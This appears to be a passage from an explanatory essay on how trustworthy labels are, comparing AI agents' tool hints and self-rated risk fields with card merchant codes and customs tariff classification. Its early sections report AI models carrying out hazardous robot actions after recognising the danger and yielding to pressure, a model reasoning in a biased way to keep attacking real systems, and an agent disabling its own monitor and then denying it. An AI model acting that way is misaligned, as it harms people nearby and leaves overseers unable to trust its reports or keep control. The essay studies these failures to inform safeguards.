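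The best evidence for current models comes from robots. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. In each of its eleven tasks, the instruction is harmless but the scene makes it dangerous to carry out. For example, somebody asks for a routine buffer solution, but the two stock bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. Each task came in six versions, ranging from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm. If the model declined, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times.

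The share of episodes with an unsafe action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. The three open-weight models account for the rise. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, while the GPT models stayed at or below 10% and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% with no trend. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. DeepSeek's model wrote that bleach and acid would release chlorine gas, poured anyway, and then wrote, "The run sheet asks for exactly this, so I carried it out."

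This gap between recognising a danger and avoiding it is alarming in a robot, but it is partly good news for self-rating. A model that describes the pour as a genuine hazard would probably write HIGH in a risk field, and the checkpoint would stop the pour. The field fails when the model doesn't notice the hazard. When models worked step by step in a control loop, they flagged the hazard in only 55% of the unsafe episodes, mentioned it without treating it as dangerous in about 13%, and did not mention it at all in 32%. So even if these models had copied their reasoning faithfully into a risk field, the field would have triggered the checkpoint in little more than half of the unsafe episodes. The rates varied widely between models. Claude Fable 5.2 flagged the hazard in all but one of its 152 unsafe episodes, while Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, both open-weight, were the least likely to flag hazards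 when controlling the simulated arm.

A HIGH rating would not have changed the outcome of every one of those Claude episodes, either. In 116 of the 152, the model first declined, then complied when the operator insisted. The same operator would probably have approved a confirmation prompt.

Shang and colleagues found that models mostly missed the risk, while Alt found that they mostly identified it and proceeded anyway. This is possibly because any safety course covers Alt's dangers, while many of the office and software risks depend on details of the situation. An agent that handles a company's files is likely to face more of these situational risks. But none of these experiments had the models fill in a risk field, so we can only infer how accurate their ratings would be from what they wrote and did.

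### When the agent's account is false

All of this assumes that a model's stated view of its action is at least sincere. Two reports from autumn 2026 cast doubt on that.

In September, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they acted against real systems. Anthropic at first accepted the explanation in the models' written reasoning that they had mistaken the real systems for simulated ones. It now says it relied too heavily on the models' statements when it described their beliefs.

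The assessment focuses on one model, Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time and without the preceding context, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls the original behaviour biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task. Anthropic later checked the record with a monitor that reads models' reasoning, and the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning. The tests involved requests for attacks and ran without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Still, if the model had rated the risk of its own actions, it would presumably have called them harmless and given a plausible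 explanation.

In the October report, an OpenAI agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project and then told the human programmer that it had not, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, and it had not determined whether the agent was following instructions too zealously or tending to evade oversight. The incident happened during internal coding work, and OpenAI did not count it among its most severe, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes. The denial matters more for labelling than the severity does, because a system that relied on the agent's word would have recorded that the monitor was still running.

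### Four causes of a bad label

Labels can be missing or wrong for several reasons, and none of these studies measured how common each reason is. Shi and colleagues say that mismatches can come from imprecise writing, stale documentation, drifting features or deceit, but they do not divide their 1,907 cases among these causes, and the code alone would rarely be enough to do so. For example, the tool that submits exchange orders without the promised approval may be deliberately deceptive, or its maker may have written the description first and never finished the feature.

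Omission is the easiest cause to detect, and some of it is accidental. The Python software kit for MCP can take a tool's description from the comment at the top of a function. A programmer who writes no comment then publishes a tool with no description, possibly without realising it. Shi and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the 2,170 blank descriptions.

Honest errors seem to cluster by server. About 8% of servers (183) account for 60% of the inconsistent tools, and tools on the same server tend to share the same type of mismatch. Shi and colleagues suggest that makers repeat their habits and reuse code templates. If so, a reviewer could learn a good deal about a server's tools by checking a few of them, and correcting one template could fix dozens of descriptions.

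The evidence on outdated descriptions is more limited. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed some 19,000 servers in the registry for 89 days and found that makers rewrote the descriptions of only 8.6%. This doesn't show how many descriptions were outdated, because an old description may still be correct if the code hasn't changed. The figure also covers only registry entries for whole servers, not the descriptions of individual tools.

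Deliberate falsehood is the least visible cause of mislabeling, and it affects different tools than the other causes do. A dishonest maker mislabels the tool that does the damage, while forgetful or careless makers have no particular reason to get that tool wrong. The Anthropic incidents fall somewhere between the two. A model that reads evidence selectively to finish its task is not necessarily lying, but its errors cluster where an accurate label would have stopped it.

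### What an untrusted hint is worth

The designers of MCP argued about this before they adopted the hints. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag known to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. Under the compromise the designers adopted, clients treat hints as untrusted by default, but each client decides how much weight to give them based on its information about the server.

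Hosmer's position is stronger than the compromise suggests. MCP's defaults already treat a tool without hints as the worst case, so a maker who fills them in can only confirm that or ask for lighter treatment. A client that applies the defaults strictly gains nothing from an unknown maker's warning and should not believe its reassurance. The hints have some value for laxer clients, which would otherwise let an unlabelled tool run, because they lose little by believing an unknown maker who says that a tool is destructive.

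The maintainers' reply is that hints work best when they remain useful even if some servers get them wrong. A policy engine can combine them with other signals, and a company that runs its own servers has good reason to believe its own labels. One can put the reply as a bargain. Suppose a client skips the confirmation for every tool marked read-only. Let *e* be the share of calls for which that mark is false, *b* the value of sparing the user one needless prompt, and *h* the average loss when a mislabelled call runs without review. Skipping pays if

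(1 − *e*)*b* > *eh*

If *e* were 3%, close to the share of described tools whose main fault was an undeclared side effect, *h* would have to be less than about 32 times *b*. Tools that can reach only public data may meet that condition, while tools that can reach a company's accounts may not.

This calculation works only if labeling errors are unrelated to harm. For a tool from a dishonest maker, *e* is 1 and *h* is as large as the maker can make it, however accurate everyone else's labels are. The client therefore has to determine whom to trust before it can use the average. According to the maintainers, most clients do this crudely, by trusting any server a user has installed. They advise anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out to use network controls or a sandbox (an environment that limits what the tool can reach), which work whether or not the hint is true.

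## What happens when merchants' payment codes are wrong?

Tool makers write their own MCP hints, but a business gets its payment code from its bank when it begins to accept cards. This merchant category code (MCC) is a four-digit number for the kind of business it runs, such as 5942 for a bookshop. Every payment includes the code, and the bank that issued the customer's card can decline the payment because of it. Card networks have worked this way for about fifty years, so they have experience with labels assigned by a third party and with people who want those labels to be false.

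### How a code reaches the customer's bank

Zmuda's *Seeing like a network* traces the codes to the 1970s, when the networks wanted to vary the fee on each sale with the risk of fraud, which is higher at a jewellery shop than at a bakery. Fees still depend on the code. PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025) lists airlines, hotels, car hire firms and restaurants as ineligible for one of Visa's commercial-card rates. A code can cost a merchant money even if no bank blocks that code, so some merchants have a reason to prefer a wrong one.

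Zmuda works for Increase, a company whose software lets other businesses issue cards. Suppose a delivery firm gives its couriers cards for buying customers' groceries. When a courier pays at a supermarket, the terminal sends a request that includes the amount, the shop's name and the code 5411, for grocery stores. Increase passes these details to the delivery firm's software, which has about four seconds to approve or decline. The firm can also decide in advance by listing the codes for which a card will or won't work. In the notation used earlier, the merchant's bank supplies *c* and whoever controls the card supplies *p*.

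### Visa's rules for choosing a code

Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* (October 2025) makes the merchant's bank responsible for assigning the correct code and lets Visa require a correction. (Visa scheduled further new codes for April 2026, according to Marqeta's *Card Network Certifications*.) The code is generally based on the line of business with the highest sales. A merchant with several lines may use a separate code for each, but it can usually put everything under the largest. For some kinds of sale, however, Visa requires a particular code.

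| Sale | Code | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A CD from a shop that sells mostly books | 5942, book stores | The shop's largest line of business |
| Flowers from a florist inside a hotel | 5992, florists | The florist's separate name, area or till |
| Petrol from a self-service pump | 5542, automated fuel dispensers | The machine that takes the payment |
| Cryptocurrency from a firm that is not a bank | 6051, which also covers foreign currency and money orders | The thing sold, however small a part of the business |
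| A bet placed in person | 7995, betting | The thing sold |
| Anything from a merchant that takes bets online | 7995, betting | The presence of gambling in the business |
| A youth league's ballpark fee, paid to a county | 9399, government services not elsewhere classified | No specific code fits |

A casino has to code its restaurant meals separately from its bets, but an online betting company has to use the gambling code for everything. A customer whose bank blocks gambling payments therefore can't buy a T-shirt from a betting site. The manual doesn't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that a bank can't see whether an online payment was for a shirt or a bet, so a merchant with two codes could code its bets as ordinary purchases.

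The October edition also requires a separate code for each website that sells distinct goods, even when one company owns them all. Banks may use the "miscellaneous" codes, most of which end in 99, only when no specific code fits. The county in the table wanted to take ballpark fees under its existing code for tax payments, but Visa says it must use the miscellaneous government code instead.

### Why loading a gambling wallet counts as gambling

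Some firms, which Visa calls ramp providers, sell cryptocurrency to cardholders and can send it to another business. Suppose a customer whose bank blocks the gambling code, 7995, uses the card to buy Ethereum from a ramp provider, which sends it to the customer's wallet at a betting site. The customer has bought currency, so the currency code, 6051, would be accurate and the gambling block would not apply. This is arbitrage, because the extra step puts the same deposit into a category with a lighter rule.

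Visa requires code 7995 when the currency goes directly to a betting site, because "the nature of the transaction is an intent to gamble". The code therefore depends on where the money is going as well as on what the first seller supplies. This works because the ramp provider knows the destination and has to evaluate the betting site's business before assigning a code. If the customer loads a general-purpose wallet instead, the correct code is 6051, and the card system has no record of whether the currency later goes to a casino.

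An operator could write a similar rule for an AI agent. Uploading the quarterly report would then count as "send outside" because the auditors can open the folder, even though the company owns it. The checkpoint could read the folder's sharing settings during the upload, but those settings would not show who will gain access the next day.

### The poker companies' invented shops

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified First Amended Complaint*, Visa and Mastercard began in about 2001 to require a particular code on internet gambling payments. Some American banks then chose to decline any payment with that code, and by October 2006 most did, but this blocked gambling payments only if they were coded correctly. That month, a new federal law made it a crime for gambling businesses to knowingly accept most forms of payment for unlawful internet gambling. Several leading companies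 left the American market, but PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker stayed.

Prosecutors alleged that the companies evaded it in several ways between late 2006 and April 2011. The most direct was to set up fictitious online florists and pet suppliers and open merchant accounts for them at banks outside the United States, so that a player's deposit looked like a purchase of pet food. The card networks often detected a false shop after a while and cut it off, so the companies kept spares. An Absolute Poker document from autumn 2007 listed about twenty shops then in use.

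The companies also allegedly used prepaid cards. A player could load one with a credit card, without the transaction being coded as gambling, and then spend the balance at a poker site. Buying a prepaid card is a real purchase, much like buying currency for a gambling wallet, but the companies allegedly created fake websites and customer reviews to make the cards appear to have other uses.

The networks kept finding the shops, which made card payments unreliable, so the companies turned increasingly to electronic cheques drawn on players' bank accounts. These required an account at an American bank, which the companies could not open under their own names. They allegedly paid outside payment processors high fees to open accounts for invented businesses. One processor, Intabill, handled at least $543 million for them from mid-2007 to March 2009.

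The disguise also caused trouble for the companies. According to an internal PokerStars document from May 2009, more than thirty business names could be in use at once. Players who saw a bicycle shop on their bank statements told their banks they had never bought anything there, and these disputes endangered the processors' relations with the banks. A false label is harder to keep up when someone who knows what the payment was for can see it. An operator could apply the same check to an agent by showing users the labels of the actions it takes for them.

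From late 2009, the companies looked for banks that would knowingly take the payments. The complaint describes an approach to SunFirst, a small Utah bank that needed capital. The processors discussed investing $10 million for more than 30% of the bank, and invested about $3.4 million. SunFirst processed over $200 million in poker payments before the federal deposit insurer ordered it to stop in November 2010. The processors did not need a false label to persuade SunFirst. The networks rely on a merchant's bank to describe the merchant honestly, but here the merchants' processors were buying a share of the bank.

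The companies settled without admitting any of this. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces $731 Million Settlement Of Money Laundering And Forfeiture* (2012), PokerStars forfeited $547 million and agreed to cover about $184 million that Full Tilt owed to players outside the United States. Full Tilt gave up virtually all its assets.

Individuals admitted more. American Banker's *Poker-Site Operator Confesses to Bank-Fraud Charge* reports that Brent Beckley, a co-owner of Absolute Poker, said he had disguised the purpose of credit-card payments. Ira Rubin, a payment processor, admitted creating dozens of websites to make gambling money look like payments to nonexistent shops, according to Fox News' *Guilty plea in online poker case in NYC*. Reason's *Online Poker Pay Processor Pleads Guilty* reports that Nelson Burtnick, who had run payments at both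 PokerStars and Full Tilt, told the court that the deception was necessary for American players to fund their accounts. Beckley received 14 months in prison and Rubin received 36.

SunFirst's vice-chairman, John Campos, was sentenced to three months in prison after pleading guilty to causing an insured bank to accept illegal gambling money. The bank earned about $1.6 million in fees from the business, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Bank Official Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court* (2012). PokerStars' founder, Isai Scheinberg, pleaded guilty in March 2020 to running an illegal gambling business, a charge that does not depend on false codes. He was the last of the eleven people originally charged to plead guilty, according to the Department's *PokerStars Founder Pleads Guilty*. The judge fined Scheinberg $30,000 and added no prison time (Brush, *PokerStars Founder Avoids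 More Jail Time After Plea*, 2020).

The pleas leave little doubt that people deliberately disguised poker payments for years. The total amounts and the number of fake shops are less certain, because those figures come mainly from the prosecutors.

### Ordinary mistakes

Most wrong codes presumably have more ordinary causes. In Digital Transactions' *Miscoded Merchants Can Be a Seven-Figure Mistake*, two employees of G2, a company that checks merchants for risk, estimate that nearly half the codes in an average portfolio are missing or should be more specific. They give no sample or method, and their employer sells a fix for the problem. They also define errors broadly. A toy shop under a miscellaneous retail code counts as an error if a code for toy shops exists, even though few card rules would treat the two codes differently. Probably well under half of codes are wrong enough to change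 a bank's decision, but we can't calculate the share from this estimate.

Some of these errors are innocent and arise because a business changes. A restaurant starts to sell alcohol, or, in an example from Visa, a beauty salon opens a spa that eventually brings in more money than the haircuts, so the code its bank correctly assigned no longer fits. Other errors are deliberate but modest, as when a merchant wants a lower rate.

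Merchants' banks have a financial reason to find these errors. The G2 employees report penalties of seven figures or more for miscoded merchants, whereas MCP has no comparable penalty for the maker of a tool with a false read-only hint. Visa's Integrity Risk Program sorts the highest-risk merchants into three tiers, and the top tier includes gambling, pharmacies, dating and adult content for sales made without a physical card. But a bank that fears fines over gambling has little reason to correct a furniture shop's code. Banks therefore probably check hardest in the same categories where merchants try hardest to deceive them, and it is unclear whether the extra checking outweighs the extra deception.

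A cardholder has much less power over a merchant's code. The US Department of Defense's rules for its purchase cards, *Merchant Authorization Controls (MAC)*, impose a hard block on 27 codes, including those for gambling, cash withdrawals, religious organisations and bail payments. An official can lift the block for a single purchase and restores it afterwards, but the cardholder must first supply the merchant's name, the exact amount, a justification and an account of the search for another supplier.

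Under the rules, a cardholder whose purchase is declined because the merchant has the wrong code should ask the card's bank which code the purchase needs, and then discuss changing the card's permissions. The rules don't describe how the cardholder can get the code corrected. The purchase can go ahead after the change, but the merchant's code stays wrong, and the card also works at every other merchant with that code until someone reverses the change. The procedure starts only when a card is declined. An organisation that relies on complaints to find wrong codes will therefore hear mostly about those that block legitimate purchases, because people have no reason to complain when a wrong code lets a forbidden purchase through.

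### The seller and the purchase

Even if every code were correct, many purchases of different kinds would still share a code, because it describes the seller and not the goods. Zmuda points out that the network normally receives no data distinguishing groceries from a flat-screen television bought at the same superstore. The delivery firm can block its couriers from paying at electronics shops, but it can't stop them from buying a television at a superstore where they buy milk. Some payments include an itemised list, though support for this is inconsistent.

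Visa's compulsory codes distinguish a few kinds of sale, such as petrol at the pump and cash from a machine, that are easy to identify because they use separate equipment. Goods on the same receipt have no equivalent marker to tell them apart. A few codes do not describe goods. The direct marketing codes cover almost any product sold by catalogue or telephone, and a marketplace with many kinds of goods can use a single code, 5262. Zmuda advises developers to treat the code as "a strong hint rather than a verdict" and to log it with every decision, so that repeated errors, such as vehicle chargers coded as utilities, show up as a pattern.

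ISO 20022, a newer standard for payment messages, has a field for a payment's purpose, such as ENRG for energy, AIRB for air travel or SALA for salary. Two payments to the same company can therefore have different purpose codes, a distinction that a merchant code cannot express. But the payer's side, which starts the transfer, also states its purpose. A card block restrains a gambler partly because the gambler does not choose the merchant's code. A gambler who could state the purpose might label a payment to a casino as energy.

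OpenHands' risk field has the same weakness, since the agent that proposes an action also rates its risk. Purpose codes are probably good for bookkeeping, where payers want their own records to be right, but if the codes are meant to control the payer, someone else has to check them. A bank could compare the stated purpose with what it knows about the recipient. Direct transfers between accounts carry no MCC, however, so the bank would have to get that information elsewhere, and blocking merchant codes would not stop these transfers.

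### Cards for AI agents

Ramp, a corporate card provider, offers Agent Cards for purchases by AI agents. The cards are meant for constrained, one-time purchases, with new card details for each checkout. Ramp's *Limits & restrictions* lists 13 blocked merchant codes, including those for betting, dating services, pharmacies, cigar shops and securities brokers.

The 13 codes are the ones Visa lists as "high integrity risk" for sales without a physical card. Visa is concerned with merchants who are more likely to trade illegally or deceptively, not with what an AI agent is likely to buy by mistake. Visa includes the code for digital games only where players wager on games of skill, and the code for computer network services only where the merchant sells access to file-sharing sites. Ramp blocks both codes entirely, so an agent cannot use the card to buy an ordinary video game.

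The block does guarantee that a payment fails if the merchant has the betting code, whatever the agent believes about the purchase. An instruction planted on a web page cannot change the code, because the merchant's bank assigned it beforehand. This makes the block much harder to manipulate than an agent's own risk rating.

However, the guarantee covers only payments on this card to merchants with the listed codes, so it doesn't rule out gambling. A betting site disguised as a pet shop would get through, as the poker companies' shops did. An agent that can also make bank transfers could pay the betting site directly. Ramp's list allows anything it doesn't forbid, so it won't stop an agent from ordering forty office chairs instead of four. A spending limit would help there, even if the furniture shop had the wrong code. Ramp's cards also don't support subscriptions, which keeps one mistaken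 purchase from turning into a monthly charge.

An agent can also get around the list when every merchant is labelled correctly. Suppose an employee asks for hay fever tablets, and the card fails at an online pharmacy. The agent might find the same tablets at a supermarket or on a general marketplace, where the code is correct and the payment succeeds. That is sensible if the company blocked pharmacies to avoid fraudulent sellers, but it defeats the rule if the company wanted to keep agents from buying medicine.

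## How do customs authorities settle disputes over tariff categories?

Tariff categories describe goods, because the duty depends on what is imported, whereas a merchant code describes the seller and is the same whether a superstore sells milk or a television. Goods often seem to fit two tariff categories, or none very well, and the choice can change how much duty the importer pays. Customs law therefore has an ordered set of rules for choosing a category, and courts hear appeals when importers and customs authorities still disagree.

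### A list for every product

Most countries base their tariffs on the Harmonized System, a common list of goods. According to the World Customs Organization's *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*, the system has more than 5,000 groups, each with a six-digit code, and covers over 98% of the world's merchandise trade. The first two digits give the chapter, the first four the heading, and all six the subheading. In the 1990s, for example, toys were in chapter 95 and dolls were under heading 9502.

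The treaty behind the list took effect in January 1988, according to the European Commission. Each party must use all the headings and subheadings unchanged and apply the common rules of interpretation (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Countries can divide the six-digit groups further and set their own duties. Two countries may therefore tax the same doll differently, but they should place it in the same six-digit group.

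The list's 5,000 groups can cover every product, including those nobody has invented yet, partly because it has many residual entries. In the American tariff of 1994, for example, one heading covered wheeled toys, another covered dolls, and "other toys" covered the rest. The rules of interpretation also include an instruction for classifying goods that fit no heading. Customs can therefore always assign a heading, although it may describe the goods poorly.

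### A doll with a trampoline

Toy Biz, an American company, imported a battery-powered doll called Jumpsie from China, boxed with a toy trampoline, two pom-poms and a comb. US Customs classified the product as a doll, with a duty of 12%, while Toy Biz called it a toy set, with a duty of 6.8%. Judge Barzilay (2003) decided the case, *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States*, at the US Court of International Trade. The case shows how courts apply the General Rules of Interpretation in order.

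Under Rule 1, customs officials start with the wording of the headings and of the legal notes to each section and chapter. Chapter titles are only for reference, as the Swiss Federal Office for Customs and Border Security's *General Rules for the Interpretation of the Harmonized System* (2013) explains. If the wording settles the matter, officials stop there. It did not settle the matter for Jumpsie, because the box contained both a doll, which "dolls" described, and a trampoline, which "other toys" described.

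Rule 2 widens the headings. An unfinished article counts as the finished one if it already has its essential character, and a reference to a material includes mixtures of it with other materials. (Jumpsie's batteries were not included, but a doll without batteries is still a doll.)

Rule 3 is for goods that could go under two or more headings, and it has three steps:

- Under 3(a), the more specific heading beats the more general one. However, if each heading covers only some of the items in a set, officials must treat the headings as equally specific. This step therefore couldn't settle where Jumpsie belonged.
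- Under 3(b), officials classify a set by the component that gives it its essential character. They can consider bulk, quantity, weight and value, and Jumpsie's doll was the largest, heaviest and most valuable part. Barzilay agreed with Customs, reasoning that a child could still play with the doll without the trampoline, whereas the trampoline would be worth less without the doll. Jumpsie was a doll, and the duty was 12%.
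- Under 3(c), if no component gives the set its essential character, officials choose the heading that comes last in numerical order. Had the case reached this step, Jumpsie would have gone under 9503, the heading Toy Biz wanted.

Rule 3(c) chooses the category with the larger heading number, regardless of the nature of dolls or trampolines. Its merit is that two officials can agree on the result even when they disagree about what is essential about a product.

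Under Rule 4, goods that fit no heading are classified with the goods to which they are "most akin". Smiszek, in an article on this rule, writes that it is rarely used and that little authoritative guidance exists, presumably because the residual entries already cover nearly everything. Rule 5 covers cases and packaging, and Rule 6 repeats the procedure to choose a subheading within the heading.

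This process works by elimination. Let *H*(*g*) be the set of headings that could cover some goods *g* after Rules 1 and 2. Each step of Rule 3 either leaves a single heading or leaves the choice to the next step, and 3(c) must leave exactly one because it takes the largest of a finite set of numbers. If *H*(*g*) is empty, Rule 4 supplies a heading. The labelling function therefore assigns every product a heading without considering the duty rate.

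### From declaration to appeal

The importer first classifies the goods by declaring a tariff code, often with the help of a customs broker. Customs can accept the code or change it and demand more duty. Before shipping the goods, an importer can usually ask for a binding ruling (called binding tariff information in the European Union). The ruling commits customs to a classification for goods that match the description in the request, so the importer can set a price knowing what the duty will be.

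An American importer who disagrees with Customs can file a protest and then go to court. By statute, the court presumes that Customs classified the goods correctly, but Barzilay noted that this presumption does not apply when the dispute is about what a heading means. On that question, an ordinary Customs ruling counts only as far as its reasoning persuades the judge.

Penalties for a wrong declaration often depend on how careful the importer was. American law sets a higher maximum for gross negligence than for ordinary negligence, and the highest for fraud. This gives importers a reason to seek advice and keep records even when they aren't sure of the right code.

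### Whether the X-Men were human

The Toy Biz case also involved about 90 action figures from Marvel comics, according to an earlier opinion by Judge Ridgway. Customs had classified them as dolls, again at 12%. Toy Biz wanted the subheading for toys representing "animals or non-human creatures (for example, robots and monsters)", at 6.8%. Toy Biz withdrew the Punisher and Peter Parker from the case, and Customs conceded Beast and Robot Wolverine, which left Barzilay to rule on the rest.

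Customs argued that the figures represented humans because they had heads, muscles, genders and nationalities, and that a few claws or robotic arms did not change that. It relied on older cases in which courts had interpreted "dolls" broadly enough to include G.I. Joe. But those cases were decided under an earlier American tariff, whose heading was simply "dolls". The tariff that replaced it in 1989 uses the phrase "dolls representing only human beings", and Barzilay assumed that Congress had added the words to change something.

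Barzilay read "only" as "exclusively", but "representing" was harder to interpret. The official notes classify angels, robots, devils and monsters as "other toys" even if their features are mostly human. If resembling a human were enough to represent one, an angel would be both a doll and an "other toy", which is impossible because "other toys" covers only what the earlier headings leave out. A figure therefore has to do more than look human to represent a human, and Barzilay concluded that even one non-human feature disqualifies it as a doll.

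This argument from the wording is persuasive, but its application to the individual figures is less so. Wolverine is an easy case because he has claws that come out from under his skin. Longshot looks like a young man with long blond hair, but he counts as non-human because his packaging and the comics present him as a mutant. Kingpin is a large man in a suit with no superpowers, yet Barzilay found that he did not represent a human being either, citing his small head, his huge hands and the "fabled Spider-Man storyline". By then the test had moved far from visible features, and a customs officer who had never read the comics would have had trouble applying it.

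Under this test, what the seller prints on the box also carries some weight. Barzilay treated the word "mutant" on the packaging as evidence, but warned that a manufacturer can't escape the doll heading just by calling a toy non-human. Here the comics independently supported the claim, and Toy Biz could not have changed the public's idea of Wolverine to save a few per cent in duty. With a new tool for AI agents, however, the maker may be the only source of information about it.

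Customs publishes its rulings with reasons, so Barzilay, an outsider, could compare them and find inconsistencies. For over a decade officials had applied a "casual observer" test, which was supposed to spare them from examining toys closely. In practice they did examine them closely, and classified one figure as a doll after noticing that its small wings could come off without damaging it. They had also classified troll figures as "other toys" and a stuffed elf as a doll, and Barzilay could not see how they reconciled the two.

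The figures had entered the country in 1993 and 1994, and Barzilay's ruling, the fourth opinion in the case, came in January 2003. Four other lawsuits had been waiting for the result. By 2002, the United States had abolished the duty on all toys, so the distinction between dolls and other toys remained in the tariff but no longer affected the duty on new imports.

### Devices that gained new functions

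A dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) arose because goods had changed while the list covering them had not, whereas in the Toy Biz case the heading had changed and the toys were much the same. The Information Technology Agreement, adopted by 29 governments in 1996, abolished duties on a list of products. Part of the list used Harmonized System codes, and part described products in words that applied "wherever they are classified". One entry covered set-top boxes with a communication function, defined as devices with a microprocessor, a modem for internet access and a function for exchanging information interactively.

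Over the next decade, set-top boxes acquired hard disks for recording television, computer monitors began to accept video from other devices, and printers learned to scan, copy and fax. The EU classified some of these as consumer products and charged duties of up to 14%. The United States, Japan and Taiwan brought a case in 2008.

*Panel Report on EC–IT Products* (Conconi and Howse, 2012) describes the EU's argument that a monitor suitable for watching films was closer to a television than to computer equipment. The EU also argued that the tariff agreement should cover new multifunctional products only after its members had reviewed the list of covered products. The complaining governments replied that if every added function took a product off the list, the agreement would soon cover very little, because information technology changes so quickly.

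The WTO panel ruled against the EU in August 2010. According to Conconi and Howse, the panel held that the commitments must be interpreted dynamically because technology changes quickly, and noted that the agreement used generic terms and that some multifunctional monitors already existed when the governments signed it. The panel's report, *European Communities and its Member States* (World Trade Organization, 2010), describes the evidence about set-top boxes. A product list from October 1996 referred to the boxes broadly, and the negotiating papers the EU submitted did not discuss hard disks or extra functions. The panel saw no reason in those papers to read the entry narrowly.

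The EU had a point about procedure, because the agreement lets members review the list and add products by consensus, and a panel that reads old entries generously may be making that decision for them. Even Conconi and Howse, who approve of the ruling, say that it effectively expanded the list. But by 2010 the members had met for thirteen years without agreeing on a single expansion, so if the EU had won, new devices would have stayed off the list until the members reached a consensus. The central disagreement is over whether a box with a hard disk is a better set-top box or a different product, and the wording from 1996 doesn't settle that.

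European officials had begun to apply new classification notes for set-top boxes before publishing them, and the EU argued that the notes were only drafts. The panel replied that calling a measure a draft did not settle its status. It found that the notes had an effect in practice, so it treated them as measures in force.

A permission system would face the same problem when a search tool gains a button for posting comments, but the WTO panel's generous reading is riskier there. By one estimate that Conconi and Howse cite, the disputed duties were worth about €300 million a year to the EU, so wrongly siding with the importers would have cost it revenue. If an operator keeps the label "read-only" on a search tool after it gains the ability to post, the agent can publish something without anyone approving it. For tools, it seems safer to let a label lapse when the functions change.

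### False declarations

The parties to these disputes disagreed openly about a category, but many importers with a reason to prefer another category declare it and hope that nobody checks. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Fisman and Wei (2003) found a way to estimate how much of this happens without identifying individual offenders.

They used the fact that two customs authorities record the same shipment. When goods go from Hong Kong to mainland China, Hong Kong records an export and China records an import. The exporter has no Chinese tax to avoid, so Hong Kong's figures should be closer to the truth. For each product *k*, Fisman and Wei defined the gap as

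gap(*k*) = log(exports that Hong Kong reports) − log(imports that China reports)

They then examined whether the gap was larger for products with higher Chinese taxes, counting both the tariff and value-added tax. In their main sample of 1,663 products in 1998, each additional percentage point of tax went with a gap about 3% larger. This connection would not be expected if the discrepancies were only clerical errors.

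An importer can produce this gap by understating the value or quantity of the goods, or by declaring them as something else. To separate these possibilities, Fisman and Wei included the average tax on similar products (the others under the same four-digit heading) in their analysis. They also repeated the analysis with quantities instead of values.

| Gap measured in | Other taxes taken into account | Change per point of the product's own tax | Change per point of tax on similar products |
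|---|---|---|---|
| Value | None | +2.9% | – |
| Value | Similar products | +6.1% | −3.2% |
| Quantity | None | +1.1%, not distinguishable from zero | – |
| Quantity | Similar products | +8.4% | −7.9% |

The quantity results are the best evidence of mislabelling. The two effects in the last row are almost equal and opposite, so the quantity gap barely changes when the taxes on a product and its neighbours rise together, but it grows when the product's tax rises above that of its neighbours. We would expect this pattern if importers declared their goods to Chinese customs as lower-taxed products. If they were mainly hiding whole crates, a higher tax should increase the gap even when the neighbours' tax rises too.

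In 1996, for example, China's tax rates within a single four-digit furniture heading differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64% higher for the items with the highest rates than for those with the lowest. China made the rates uniform in 1997, so importers no longer had anything to gain by calling one kind of furniture another, and the 64% difference shrank to about 3%.

Tax rates explain only about 2% of the variation in the gap across products, so most of the discrepancies have other causes. One is that Chinese customs sometimes recorded goods from Taiwan or elsewhere as Hong Kong's. Fisman and Wei argue that this adds noise without creating a false link to taxes, because the same rate applies wherever the goods come from. When they analysed changes from 1997 to 1998 instead of levels, they found a similar pattern but weaker evidence of mislabelling. The method can't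 identify a particular false declaration or show whether an official helped. It also misses importers who redesign a product to fit a lower-taxed category, since both authorities would then record the new category truthfully.

In a follow-up study, *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2005) found that traders sent a larger share of a product through Hong Kong when China's tariff on it was higher, though the detour brought no legal tax advantage. This result fits the first study but does not independently confirm it, because the two studies share two researchers and concern the same trade.

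Fisman and Wei's results suggest that an operator should expect more false labels where neighbouring categories have very different rules. If "write" runs immediately and "send outside" waits an hour for approval, the maker of an upload tool has a reason to choose "write". Fisman and Wei found that tax rates had little effect on evasion when they were low, but that evasion rose steeply once the rate passed about 34%. This may mean that small savings don't justify a false declaration, which takes effort and risks punishment however small the saving. An agent or tool maker can enter a false label with almost no effort or risk, so even a small difference between rules might be enough to encourage it.

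### What Canada's auditors could not check

Official checks can find individual errors, but they seldom give an error rate for all imports. *Report 2, Customs Duties, from the 2017 Spring Reports* (2017), by the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, describes the Auditor General's audit of the country's border agency. Over the previous fifteen years, when the agency checked specific goods, it found that importers had misclassified them more than 20% of the time. The agency aimed many of its checks at imports it considered risky, so the share for all goods was probably lower. In 2015–16 its checks found that importers should have paid $42 million more. About half of that was due to misclassification, equal to around 0.4% of the more than $5 billion Canada collected in duties that year. This figure leaves out errors the agency didn't find.

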